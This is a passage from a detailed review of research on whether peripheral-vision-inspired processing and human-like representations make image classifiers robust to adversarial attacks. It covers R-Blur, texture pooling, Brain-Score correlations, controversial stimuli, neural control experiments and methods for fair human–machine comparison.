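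These results passed the usual checks for gradient masking, and raising the number of steps from 5 to 20 hardly changed the gain. But the retinal method did badly in a later comparison. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, trained it on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and attacked it with 25 steps of APGD. It scored 2.2 per cent, and a network that averaged over five randomly rotated, shifted and slanted copies of the image scored 2.0 per cent, a difference of four images out of 2,000.

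The new test used a different network, different fixation points and a different attack, so we can't say which change removed the gain. But retinal sampling clearly doesn't help in every setting, even against attacks much smaller than those at which Reddy and colleagues saw the benefit fade.

### Blur, colour loss and noise

Shah and Raj's own method, R-Blur, imitates the periphery with blur and loss of colour. It adds random noise to the image, then makes a colour copy and a grey copy. It blurs the colour copy more strongly the further a pixel is from the fixation point, and the grey copy strongly everywhere, though slightly less further out. The standard deviation of the blur is

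$$\sigma(e) = 0.05\,W\,(1 - D(e))$$

where $W$ is the width of the visual field and $D(e)$ the estimated acuity at eccentricity $e$, of colour vision for one copy and of grey vision for the other. For an image 224 pixels wide, the strongest blur is about 11 pixels. R-Blur then mixes the two copies, giving the grey one more weight further out. At test, a model of human gaze chooses five fixation points, and the network averages its scores over them.

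These are the percentages of ImageNet photographs that Shah and Raj's networks classified correctly. The second column averages over attacks of several sizes, up to an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.008, or about 2/255. The third covers ordinary corruptions such as snow and motion blur.

| Network | No attack | Under attack | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3 | 0.1 | 33.6 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 68.3 | 2.0 | 30.8 |
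| Retinal sampling | 67.7 | 2.2 | 32.5 |
| VOne front end | 68.7 | 11.9 | 35.8 |
| R-Blur | 60.5 | 17.2 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial training | 61.3 | 43.5 | 34.2 |

R-Blur was the most robust of the biologically inspired methods, but adversarial training gave two and a half times its accuracy under attack. Both cost about 9 or 10 points on ordinary photographs. The attacks suited adversarial training, because that network had practised on similar perturbations of the same maximum size. R-Blur did better on corruptions, which neither network had practised on, although its added noise and blur resemble some of them. (Shah and Raj left out Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur for this reason.)

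Shah and Raj hope that better fixation points would recover the accuracy lost on ordinary photographs. They tried 49 fixation points on each image and counted the image as correct if the network was right from any of them, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 10 percentage points. However, any classifier would benefit from having 49 attempts at each image when only one has to be right.

Their evaluation was more careful than the earlier ones. They fixed the noise in advance so that it couldn't interfere with the attack. Running the attack for more than 25 steps barely lowered accuracy, and averaging the gradient over ten samples made no difference. A straight-through estimator made the attack weaker, which suggests that the ordinary gradient was already useful. However, they computed the fixation points on unattacked images and kept them the same during the attack, so the attack could not move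 them. They also didn't run the other attacks in AutoAttack.

The VOne front end still had some advantage over the ordinary ResNet when its noise was fixed in the same way. This suggests that its robustness doesn't come only from randomness, though Shah and Raj describe the further gradient checks only for R-Blur.

They also used a method called randomised smoothing, which gives a guarantee against every attack within a certain size. It classifies 100,000 noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then no perturbation of $\ell_2$ length below

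$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Masked gradients can't produce such a guarantee. On 200 images, the share that R-Blur classified correctly with a guarantee was close to its measured accuracy under attack. Strictly, the guarantee covers the vote over noisy copies and not a single run of the network, but it makes it unlikely that the whole gain is an illusion.

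But most of the gain probably doesn't come from peripheral vision. Shah and Raj removed the parts of R-Blur one at a time and tested it on ten classes from Ecoset, another collection of photographs. The complete method scored about 45 per cent at $\epsilon$ = 0.008, where an ordinary network scores almost zero. Removing the noise during training lowered robustness most, followed by removing the eccentricity-dependent blur. Using only one fixation point also lowered it considerably, and keeping full colour lowered it slightly.

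The noise imitates the random firing of receptors in the eye. R-Blur adds it everywhere, including at the point of gaze, so it isn't specific to the periphery. A network trained with the same noise but no blur had slightly higher guaranteed accuracy than R-Blur, as long as the test noise was as strong as the training noise. The simplified case above roughly predicts this, since noise discourages large weights in every direction.

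Blur still helps. When the test noise was twice as strong as the training noise, R-Blur's guaranteed accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of about 1 was more than 10 points higher than that of the network trained with noise alone. R-Blur trained without noise also kept more than half the guaranteed accuracy of the full version. One likely reason is that blurring averages out random noise.

How the blur varies across the image seems to matter more than how strong it is. Blurring the whole image almost as strongly as R-Blur blurs the periphery helped very little and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images. Strengthening R-Blur's blur beyond a fifth of its usual setting had no significant effect. Perhaps uneven blur helps in combination with multiple fixations, because a perturbation then has to succeed with different parts of the image in focus. An experiment that varied the blur and the number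 of fixations independently could test this.

### Texture pooling

Blur doesn't reproduce crowding, so none of these results tests the kind of loss that Harrington and Deza meant. Gant, Banburski and Deza (2021) came closer in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module in a CNN*. Their module replaces the detail in each peripheral pooling region with matching texture before the image reaches the classifier. As a control, they also distorted the module's internal features in ways that don't correspond to texture.

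According to Shah and Raj, networks with this texture module were more robust than ordinary ones and scored 40 per cent against five steps of PGD at $\epsilon$ = 0.005, or about 1.3/255. They compare this with nearly 50 per cent for R-Blur under a larger and longer attack, but they did not run the texture module themselves, so we can't tell from the two scores which method is better. Five steps is also a weak attack on a network that processes its input so heavily. Without a stronger test, the 40 per cent is best read as an upper limit on the module's robustness to perturbations of that size.

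Deza and Konkle (2020), in *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*, made a cleaner comparison between texture and blur, although they did not attack their networks. They trained networks to recognise 20 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and waterfalls, from images with one of four treatments: texture outside the centre of gaze, blur that increased away from the centre, uniform blur, or almost no distortion. They set the strength of both blurs so that the blurred and texture images were equally similar to the originals on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. For each treatment, they trained ten networks of each of two designs, so chance differences between networks are a much smaller concern than in most of this work.

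The texture networks recognised scenes about as well as networks trained on nearly undistorted images, and better than either kind of blur network. They also performed better when part of the picture was missing. More information in their input doesn't seem to explain this, because by most other measures the texture images differed more from the originals than the blurred images did.

The texture networks depended on fine detail about as much as the undistorted networks did, or more, while both kinds of blur network depended on coarse structure. Perturbations against standard networks often exploit fine patterns that people overlook, so this gives some reason to doubt that texture pooling would protect a network as well as blur does. But fine detail isn't necessarily fragile, and only attacking the networks would show how well they resist. Deza and Konkle call the effect of texture on adversarial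 robustness an open question.

Training on COCO-Periph doesn't settle the question either, because its mixed results are for ordinary corruptions rather than attacks. The evidence that texture pooling helps a network resist attack is therefore much weaker than the evidence for blur with noise, even though texture pooling better models what people lose in peripheral vision.

### Training on gaze-centred video

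More recent work comes closer to the visual experience that the conjecture describes. *VEDB SimCLR ResNet-18 – Periph-NF* (Diaz and Henderson, 2026) documents a network trained on first-person video recorded with the wearer's eye movements. Diaz and Henderson trained four versions of ResNet-18 on about 377,000 frames. One used whole frames, one used only the area around the point of gaze, and two used only the surroundings. For one of those two, they applied a texture transform of the kind Deza and Konkle used. The networks were trained without labels to represent altered copies of the same frame similarly.

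Diaz and Henderson then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its features. The network trained on whole frames scored 25.6 per cent at recognising 365 kinds of place, the central one 21.9, the peripheral one 20.3 and the texture one 20.5. Adding texture to the periphery thus hardly changed place recognition, but it lowered the score for classifying scenes from the video collection itself from 36.6 to 30.9, on a measure that gives every class equal weight. They trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The texture transform also unintentionally altered the grey disc that covered the centre of each frame.

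Diaz and Henderson report no adversarial attacks, but the trained networks are public, so others could add a classifier and run AutoAttack on all four. When Diaz and Henderson used the networks to predict brain activity, they showed them photographs without peripheral processing. An attack under the same conditions would test the robustness of what the networks had learned, without any protection from an input filter.

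None of the four versions quite matches the conjecture, though, because none learned to link a sharp central view of an object with a scrambled peripheral view of it. The same video could be used to train one that did, since a wearer glancing around a room sees the same cup both ways within seconds. The experimenters could train one network to treat those two views as alike, and another to treat the sharp view and a noisy copy as alike, with the noise changing the image as much as the scrambling does. If the first network resisted attacks on sharp images better than the second, that would be good evidence that peripheral vision adds a benefit beyond that of noise.

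## Whether human-like models resist attack better

Researchers can check whether existing networks that are more human-like are also harder to attack, instead of building peripheral processing into a network. So far the link looks weak, and its size and even its direction depend on how researchers measure similarity to humans.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two observers who rarely make mistakes agree on most images, even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

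$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

Here $o$ is the observed agreement, the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement $e$ is what their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would produce if their errors were independent:

$$e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Suppose two observers are each right 80 per cent of the time. By chance, both would be right on 64 per cent of images and both wrong on 4 per cent, so $e$ is 0.68. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, then

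$$\kappa = \frac{0.76 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.25$$

Raw agreement is most misleading when accuracy is high. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two observers who are each 95 per cent correct agree on at least 90 per cent of images, even if they never miss the same one. In that case, their kappa would be slightly negative.

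Kappa ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so a person who mistakes a dog for a cat counts as agreeing with a network that mistakes it for a truck. Kappa can also reach 1 only if both observers are equally accurate. If one scores 80 per cent and the other 60, they can agree on at most 80 per cent of images, and kappa cannot exceed 0.55.

Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. In their laboratory, 90 people completed 85,120 trials in total, choosing among 16 categories after seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds. The best of the 52 networks they tested matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. But people's errors agreed far more with other people's errors than with the networks'. Most networks made much the same errors as each other, whatever their design.

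On five of the sets, people were more accurate than the networks, and the more accurate networks made more human-like errors. On the other 12, the more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. The best networks were more accurate than people on those sets, and this mismatch may have lowered kappa. Networks trained on very large collections made the most human-like errors, notably CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images.

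Five of the networks had gone through adversarial training of different strengths. The stronger the training, the more a network classified by shape instead of texture, as people do. But stronger training also made the networks less like people, because they coped worse with random distortions, and turning the pictures by 90 degrees cut accuracy by half. Geirhos and colleagues did not attack any of these networks, all of which are now at least five years old.

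### Robust accuracy across 118 networks

Hoak and colleagues attacked their networks with AutoAttack and compared each network's accuracy under attack with its likeness scores from Brain-Score, a public library of tests for models of vision. Brain-Score has 106 benchmarks. The neural ones compare a network's activations with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, the behavioural ones compare its answers with people's, and the engineering ones test its performance on distorted or unfamiliar images. Hoak and colleagues averaged each network's scores within each group.

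| Benchmarks averaged | Most variance in robust accuracy explained | Perturbation sizes with a significant link |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | 0.25/255 only |
| Engineering | 27% | 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 |

Thirteen per cent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, which could easily arise without a direct link between neural likeness and robust accuracy. A third property that correlated at 0.6 with both would be enough to produce it.

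Ordinary accuracy is one candidate for such a property, because a network can't keep a correct answer under attack if it never had one:

$$A_{\text{robust}} = A_{\text{ordinary}} \times (\text{share of correct answers that survive the attack})$$

When the perturbation is tiny, many answers stay correct, so the first factor matters a good deal. This may be why the engineering scores predicted robust accuracy best and why that link disappeared at the largest perturbation. Correlating the likeness scores with the second factor alone would be more informative.

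Hoak and colleagues also correlated each benchmark with robust accuracy, because averages can hide individual benchmarks that do better. Among the strongest were two that use recordings from V1 and V2 made while monkeys viewed textures. Others used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They conclude that the best indicators assess a preference for texture over shape, which is confusing wording because scores on the conflicting pictures rise when a network relies on shape. The more robust networks therefore relied more on shape in those pictures, which fits what Geirhos and colleagues saw after adversarial training. A handful of adversarially trained networks among the 118 could account for the whole pattern.

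The behavioural benchmarks often correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger perturbation sizes. Hoak and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Possibly it happens because some of these benchmarks use distorted images, which adversarially trained networks handle badly. A robust network would then score as less human-like because it fails on images that people find easy. Some of the individual correlations must also be due to chance. The 106 benchmarks and three perturbation sizes give 318 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

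The choice of networks also limits the result. Brain-Score had results for 434 models, but only 197 were available to download, and some of those were excluded because they failed to load, did not use ImageNet's labels or could not run under AutoAttack. The remaining 118 are the ones researchers happened to submit and maintain. They often include several variants of the same design, so they provide less information than 118 independent networks would.

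Hoak and colleagues kept the attacks weak so that the networks' scores would spread out. At the usual strength of 4/255, nearly all ordinarily trained networks would score around zero, and any correlation would mostly reflect the difference between ordinary and robust networks. However, because the attacks were weak, the study provides little evidence about the networks that engineers would choose for their robustness.

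### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Those networks have improved a lot. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, most of them from the February 2025 ranking on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, they classified between 38.8 and 62.3 per cent of photographs correctly, compared with 70 to 80 per cent without an attack. The best, a transformer called Swin-L, still lost about a fifth of its correct answers.

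Reznik and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether robust classifiers sort images into categories as people do. Because people and good classifiers mostly agree on ordinary photographs, they used controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two models confidently give different answers. Tal Golan and others had introduced these in 2020 with small, simple pictures. In Reznik's experiments, people tended to agree with the robust network when the images were made to have it disagree with a standard one, but they often could not recognise anything in images made to have two robust networks disagree.

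To get more recognisable images, Reznik and colleagues searched only among pictures that BigGAN can produce. BigGAN is a network that learned to generate images resembling ImageNet photographs. The procedure had four steps:

1. They picked two of four robust classifiers and two of eight classes, such as lion and container ship. One classifier was to see a lion, the other a ship.
2. BigGAN turned 128 random numbers and a mixture of the two class labels into a picture.
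3. An evolutionary search tried 22 settings at a time, for up to 500 rounds, and moved towards those that lowered $-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$, where $f_1(A \mid x)$ is the probability that the first classifier gives to class $A$ and $f_2(B \mid x)$ the probability that the second gives to class $B$. The search needs no gradients, so masked gradients can't mislead it.
4. They ran the search at least eight times for every combination and kept the three most controversial pictures. Six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes gave 1,008 images.

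Sixty people each judged 168 of the images online, with no time limit. They chose between the two labels and reported how sure they were. Ten people judged each image.

| Classifier | Correct, no attack | Correct under AutoAttack at 4/255 | Agreement with people on images made to target it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
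| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

All four classifiers agreed with people about half the time, as expected by chance. People's answers matched the majority choice of the others who had seen the same image 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Even where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3 to 54.5 per cent of the time. When Reznik and colleagues also took confidence into account, they found a weak correspondence with people for the two convolutional networks and no reliable one for the two transformers.

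These figures look damning, but much of the result follows from how the images were selected. On each image the two classifiers give opposite answers, and a person must choose one of them. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of answers that match each classifier, then

$$a_1 + a_2 = 1$$

for every pair. The average over all four classifiers therefore has to be 50 per cent, as it is in the table. It would be 50 per cent even if each classifier agreed with people on 99 out of 100 ordinary pictures, provided the search could find the exceptions.

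Reznik and colleagues reply that the selection did not force any single classifier to chance. When they simulated people's answers from one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9 per cent. They are right, but the other three would have had to average about 38 per cent to compensate. The near-equal scores show that none of the four is clearly closer to people than the rest, but not how far all four are from people.

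The 17 classifiers that took no part in making or selecting the images give better evidence, because the procedure did not determine their scores. On average, they agreed with individual people on 67.3 per cent of answers (range 60.7 to 73.2 per cent), while people agreed with one another on 81.3 per cent. If each label is equally likely by chance, the chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is about 0.35 between a classifier and a person and 0.63 between two people. Kappa here compares the answers themselves because these images have no correct label.

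Even this gap probably exaggerates the difference on ordinary pictures. The 17 classifiers learned from the same photographs as the four used to shape the images, and several share their designs, so some of the images that mislead those four would mislead them too. Nobody searched for images on which two people disagree, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether such a search would also lower agreement between people.

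Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones were not more human-like. Agreement with people had correlations between −0.31 and 0.15 with size, ordinary accuracy and robustness, and none was significant. With 17 networks, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be significant, and all of these networks were robust to begin with, so they varied little in robustness. Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers differ from people, but they did not show the images to any standard network, so they could not determine whether adversarial training made the classifiers more or less human-like.

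### Changing what people see

Other experiments suggest that it brought them closer. These experiments use a network to alter a photograph, then test whether the change affects people as it affects the network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet, as Harrington and Deza had. They used a ResNet-50 to alter each photograph, moving it either away from its own class or towards a chosen one. People then saw the result for 200 milliseconds at the centre of gaze and picked one of the nine classes.

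When image changes were generated using a robust network with an $\ell_2$ limit of 30, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer named the original class. When the changes targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent expected from guessing. Changes generated using a standard network under the same limit had almost no effect on people. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class also had almost no effect, so the size of the change can't explain the result. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

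These attacks are perceptible, though. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, an $\ell_2$ length of 30 changes each value by about 20 steps out of 255. An attack limited to 4/255 per value has a length of at most about 6. The results show that a fairly modest, well-chosen change can turn one object into another for a human viewer, and that a robust network can be used to find such a change.

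People were also harder to mislead than a robust network. For a fair comparison, Gaziv and colleagues showed the altered pictures to a second robust network, trained separately from the guide, and people needed roughly twice the perturbation to be misled as often. Training on larger perturbations did not always produce a better guide. The guide trained on perturbations of length 3 misled people more efficiently than those trained on length 1 or 10.

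### Predicting neurons and controlling them

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried the same approach on neurons. They recorded from about ten sites at a time in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, the last stage of the ventral stream. Overnight they fitted a network to the recordings and used it to alter new photographs, so as to raise the activity of chosen sites without disturbing the others. The next day they showed the monkeys the results. If $\Delta$ is the change in activity across the sites and $\hat{u}$ the intended direction, the intended effect and the side effect are

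$$\Delta\cdot\hat{u} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta - (\Delta\cdot\hat{u})\,\hat{u}$$

The intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses, about two and a half times the side effect. The network had predicted a larger effect and fewer side effects than the monkeys' neurons showed, but it mostly ranked the directions correctly from easy to hard. Reznik and colleagues class this network as adversarially trained, but the experiment had no standard network for comparison, so it can't show whether the training contributed to these results.

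Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted a robust and a standard ResNet-50 to the same IT sites. The two networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to produce 11 versions of ten photographs, meant to drive a site from well below its usual response to well above it. The correlation between intended and measured responses averaged 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the standard one in the first monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in the second. These averages come from only five sites in each animal, but the gap was large in both.

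The same group extended the work to ten networks and five macaques. Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) reports that adversarially trained versions of a ResNet and a vision transformer controlled neurons as intended, with images that looked more shape-like than those from the other networks. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Prince and others for the same advantage.

How can two networks predict a neuron equally well and differ so much at controlling it? Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain it with a simple linear model. Suppose the neuron responds as $w\cdot x$ to an image with features $x$, and the fitted weights are wrong by $\Delta w$. The average squared error on natural images, with the features centred on zero, is then

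$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta w \cdot x)^2\big] = \Delta w^{\top}\Sigma\,\Delta w$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features. Natural images vary little in their finest detail, so even large errors in the weights for fine detail hardly affect the prediction. But a program that designs an image to drive the neuron moves along the fitted weights themselves, and so puts those errors straight into the picture. The result is a fine pattern to which the real neuron hardly responds.

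Neural benchmarks like those behind Hoak and colleagues' correlations mostly measure how well a model predicts responses to a fixed set of images. If they miss the way in which robust networks are most brain-like, the 13 per cent figure understates the link between being brain-like and resisting attack.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, reached a similar conclusion from existing fMRI recordings of four people. Their networks were about equally good at predicting activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Perturbations too small for people to notice changed the standard networks' predictions drastically and the robust networks' much less. Perturbations designed on one standard network mostly failed to affect the others, while those designed on robust networks carried over.

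The study shows that robust networks make steadier predictions under these perturbations, but nobody has recorded brain activity in response to them, so the accuracy of the predictions is untested. Real brain areas may not be as steady. Gaziv and colleagues cite recordings in which single sites in the monkey visual system were unexpectedly sensitive to small changes selected using a robust network.

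Some evidence also suggests that robust networks are no more brain-like than ordinary ones. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares, image by image, how strongly a network's activations and a monkey's neurons point to one category over another. For nine adversarially trained networks, the correlation with V4 and IT was 0.27, slightly lower than for ordinary networks. The nine networks had a correlation of 0.69 with one another, despite their different designs. On this measure, adversarial training made networks converge on a shared solution that differed from the monkey's.

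### Shared evidence and private quirks

These results are easier to reconcile if we split a network's evidence for one class over another into two parts:

$$s_i(x) = h(x) + u_i(x)$$

Here $h$ is the part that network $i$ shares with people, and $u_i$ is the part specific to that network. Adding the two parts is a simplification, because they may combine in other ways, but it reproduces most of the findings.

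Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs to raise $s_1$, which they could do by raising either $h$ or $u_1$. As with the inverted images, raising $u_1$ was enough for a standard network, and people couldn't see the changes. For a robust network, they had to raise $h$ too, and people saw the new object.

The controversial images instead push $s_1$ up and $s_2$ down. The difference between the two is

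$$s_1(x) - s_2(x) = u_1(x) - u_2(x)$$

and the shared part cancels. Nothing in the search favours one human answer over the other, so people side with each classifier about half the time. A third classifier still has $h$ in common with people, and it agrees with them more often than chance but less often than people agree with each other. The same reasoning covers the 2020 result, in which people sided with the robust network against the standard one, since only the robust network required visible changes.

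A network can use much of the same evidence as people and still put its category boundaries in different places. Adversarial training keeps the label fixed only within a small distance of each training photograph. The controversial images lie farther away, where, as Reznik and colleagues note, the training gives no direct guidance. Feather and colleagues' results also suggest that the match with people is only partial, since people recognised the metamers of robust networks better than those of standard networks, but less well than photographs.

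Adversarial training seems to make models somewhat more human-like. Testing the reverse, whether being human-like makes models more robust, requires experiments that change how human-like they are. A few have done this by making networks match neural responses more closely. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites one in which training networks to match monkey IT responses made them both harder to attack and more like people in their behaviour. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) also reports that guiding a network with neural data improved its robustness. *Monkey upload* (2026) describes similar gains from earlier work that trained the first stages of networks to match V1.

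These results give some support to the idea that brain-like processing protects a network, but any extra constraint during training can act as a regulariser. To attribute the protection to brain-like processing, an experimenter has to show that recordings paired with the right images help more than recordings paired with the wrong ones.

### The missing peripheral comparison

None of these studies tests whether networks that make human-like errors on peripheral tasks have higher robust accuracy, as Harrington and Deza's question would suggest. Geirhos and colleagues showed pictures 3 degrees wide in the middle of the screen, where they fell within the fovea. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also tested central vision, and the participants who judged the controversial images could look wherever they liked.

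Researchers could test whether human-like models resist attack better by giving many classifiers images from a model of the periphery, calculating their error consistency with people who see the originals at the matching eccentricity, and running AutoAttack on the same classifiers. They would need to compare robust and standard networks of similar ordinary accuracy, because accuracy can raise or lower a network's likeness to people. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the parts of a picture that matter to 84 networks with the parts that matter to people. Relative to how well people match each other, the best match was 38 per cent, for an older network, DenseNet-121. The most accurate network tested, a ConvNeXt, reached only 22 per cent. By contrast, on the five sets of altered pictures where people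 still outperformed networks, the more accurate networks made more human-like errors.

The comparison would also need far more pictures than COCO-Periph's human experiment provides. For the two observers in the worked example, the 95 per cent margin of error on kappa is roughly

$$\frac{1.96}{1-e}\sqrt{\frac{o(1-o)}{n}}$$

With the 24 scenes that Harrington and colleagues analysed, the margin is about ±0.53 around a kappa of 0.25, which is too wide to establish that the two observers shared errors at all. Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 would take about 2,700 images at each eccentricity.

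## Putting people and machines under the same limits

A person sees most of a scene through peripheral vision, while a network receives every pixel at full resolution and has to choose from a fixed list of labels. Even in a test with thousands of images, a difference between their scores may come from these conditions rather than from how they recognise objects.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who stumbles over a very long sentence knows the grammar but runs out of working memory. By contrast, someone who has never learned Mandarin fails to understand a Mandarin sentence because they don't know the language.

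Psychologists who study infants and animals often have to work out whether a failure comes from a lack of knowledge or from some other limit. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. In experiments that only required looking, they stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests they do know something about gravity. Removing a limit can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised one, Nim, with sign language. He learned some signs but no grammar, a failure that his vocal tract couldn't explain.

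When comparing people with networks, Firestone recommends giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a task suited to it. COCO-Periph, for example, limits the machine by removing detail that peripheral vision would lose.

A network's defenders could excuse any failure as a matter of performance rather than competence. Firestone proposes removing the suspected constraint and checking whether the failure remains, but his own example of a lasting failure shows how hard that is. Nine convolutional networks had scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one problem that people grasp from six examples, the best network did not improve even with a million. Firestone considered this a deep difference because neither eyesight nor the choice of answers could explain it.

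In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) then trained a ResNet-50 on such problems. It reached high accuracy on all of them with 28,000 examples. This network was much deeper than the earlier ones, which had at most six layers, and it was pretrained on ImageNet. Firestone knew of the result and called it inefficient brute force. But Funke and colleagues point out that learning speed is hard to compare fairly, because people come to the task after a lifetime of seeing.

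### Five checks on a comparison

Funke and colleagues propose five checks, each of which can guide a concrete decision about the design of an experiment:

| Check | A decision it leads to |
|---|---|
| Isolate the property of interest | Shrink a network's filters so that it can use only small patches, and keep the rest of the design |
| Align the conditions | Select test images for the network by the procedure that selected them for people |
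| Separate necessary from sufficient mechanisms | Before concluding that a task needs feedback, try a larger network without feedback |
| Test whether a result generalises | Change the colour or width of the lines without retraining the network |
| Resist human bias | Find out whether a system that can't use the human strategy succeeds anyway |

They tried several of these checks on a task in which the observer decides whether a line figure is closed. People were right 88 per cent of the time and a ResNet-50 99.95 per cent. The network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or width, which suggests that it was not tracing the whole line, which is what people are thought to do. BagNet-33, a network that can use only patches 33 pixels wide, reached nearly 90 per cent because the distracting lines were all fairly long, so a short line with a loose end indicated an open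 figure. The ResNet-50 probably relied on something else, because it coped with short distracting lines and BagNet did not.

Human bias can also lead people to judge other systems against an inflated idea of human ability, which Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Funke and colleagues may do this themselves. They expected people to cope with all 15 altered versions of the drawings, but they report a human score for only one of them, the version with white lines.

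Funke and colleagues illustrate aligned conditions with small crops of photographs. Earlier researchers had cropped or shrunk pictures until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who could name it fell by 0.71, while the networks' scores on the same crops fell by only 0.14. This suggested that people depend on precise features that networks don't use. However, the earlier researchers had picked the crops at the point where people fail. When Funke and colleagues used BagNet-33 to pick the crops instead, its score fell by 0.99.

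The sizes of the two drops aren't strictly comparable, because one is a share of people and the other is a change in the probability a single network assigns. Still, the network's recognition can clearly collapse suddenly. The same concern applies to COCO-Periph, because the researchers kept replacing its photographs until people found them hard enough.

### Adversarial images shown for a fraction of a second

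People usually look at adversarial images under much easier conditions than machines do, so the deep difference these images seem to show between the two may come partly from the conditions. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) limited how long people could look. They also put a retina-like stage in front of the networks that blurs the image more towards its edges, so an attack can't rely on detail that the eye could not resolve.

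They attacked ten networks at once, combining the probabilities $P_k$ that the networks assign to a class $y$ as a geometric mean:

$$P_{\text{all}}(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \log P_k(y \mid x)\right)$$

A very low probability from any one network pulls the mean down, so the perturbation has to work on all ten. It could change each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255, eight times the usual limit of 4. People could see the change, but with enough time they would normally still name the original object.

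Thirty-eight people each saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast masks, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Since any visible perturbation might make a picture harder to recognise, Elsayed and colleagues also added an upside-down version of each perturbation to the same picture. The flipped version had almost no effect on two networks that had not been used to create the attack, whereas the original perturbation succeeded against them 57 to 89 per cent of the time.

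People made more errors with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. Their accuracy was lower with the original in 61 of 91 comparisons, each for one person and one pair of classes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appear to be the same data and give a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the average increase in errors. This effect is much smaller than in the networks, which failed almost completely.

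In a second test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time, which a general loss of image quality can't explain. The bias was reliable only when they answered quickly.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest that, with more time, feedback in the brain protects people from the attack. The evidence for this is weak. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, people misclassified 13.5 per cent of the attacked pictures and 8.9 per cent of the controls. The attack still added 4.6 points to the error rate, though this is less than most of the range for brief viewing. The perturbations may simply have covered details that people need to tell cats from dogs. Elsayed and colleagues also didn't test people on the same attack made without the retina-like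 stage, so its contribution is unknown. They compared the two kinds of image only by eye, using a single picture of a cat.

### Guessing the machine's label

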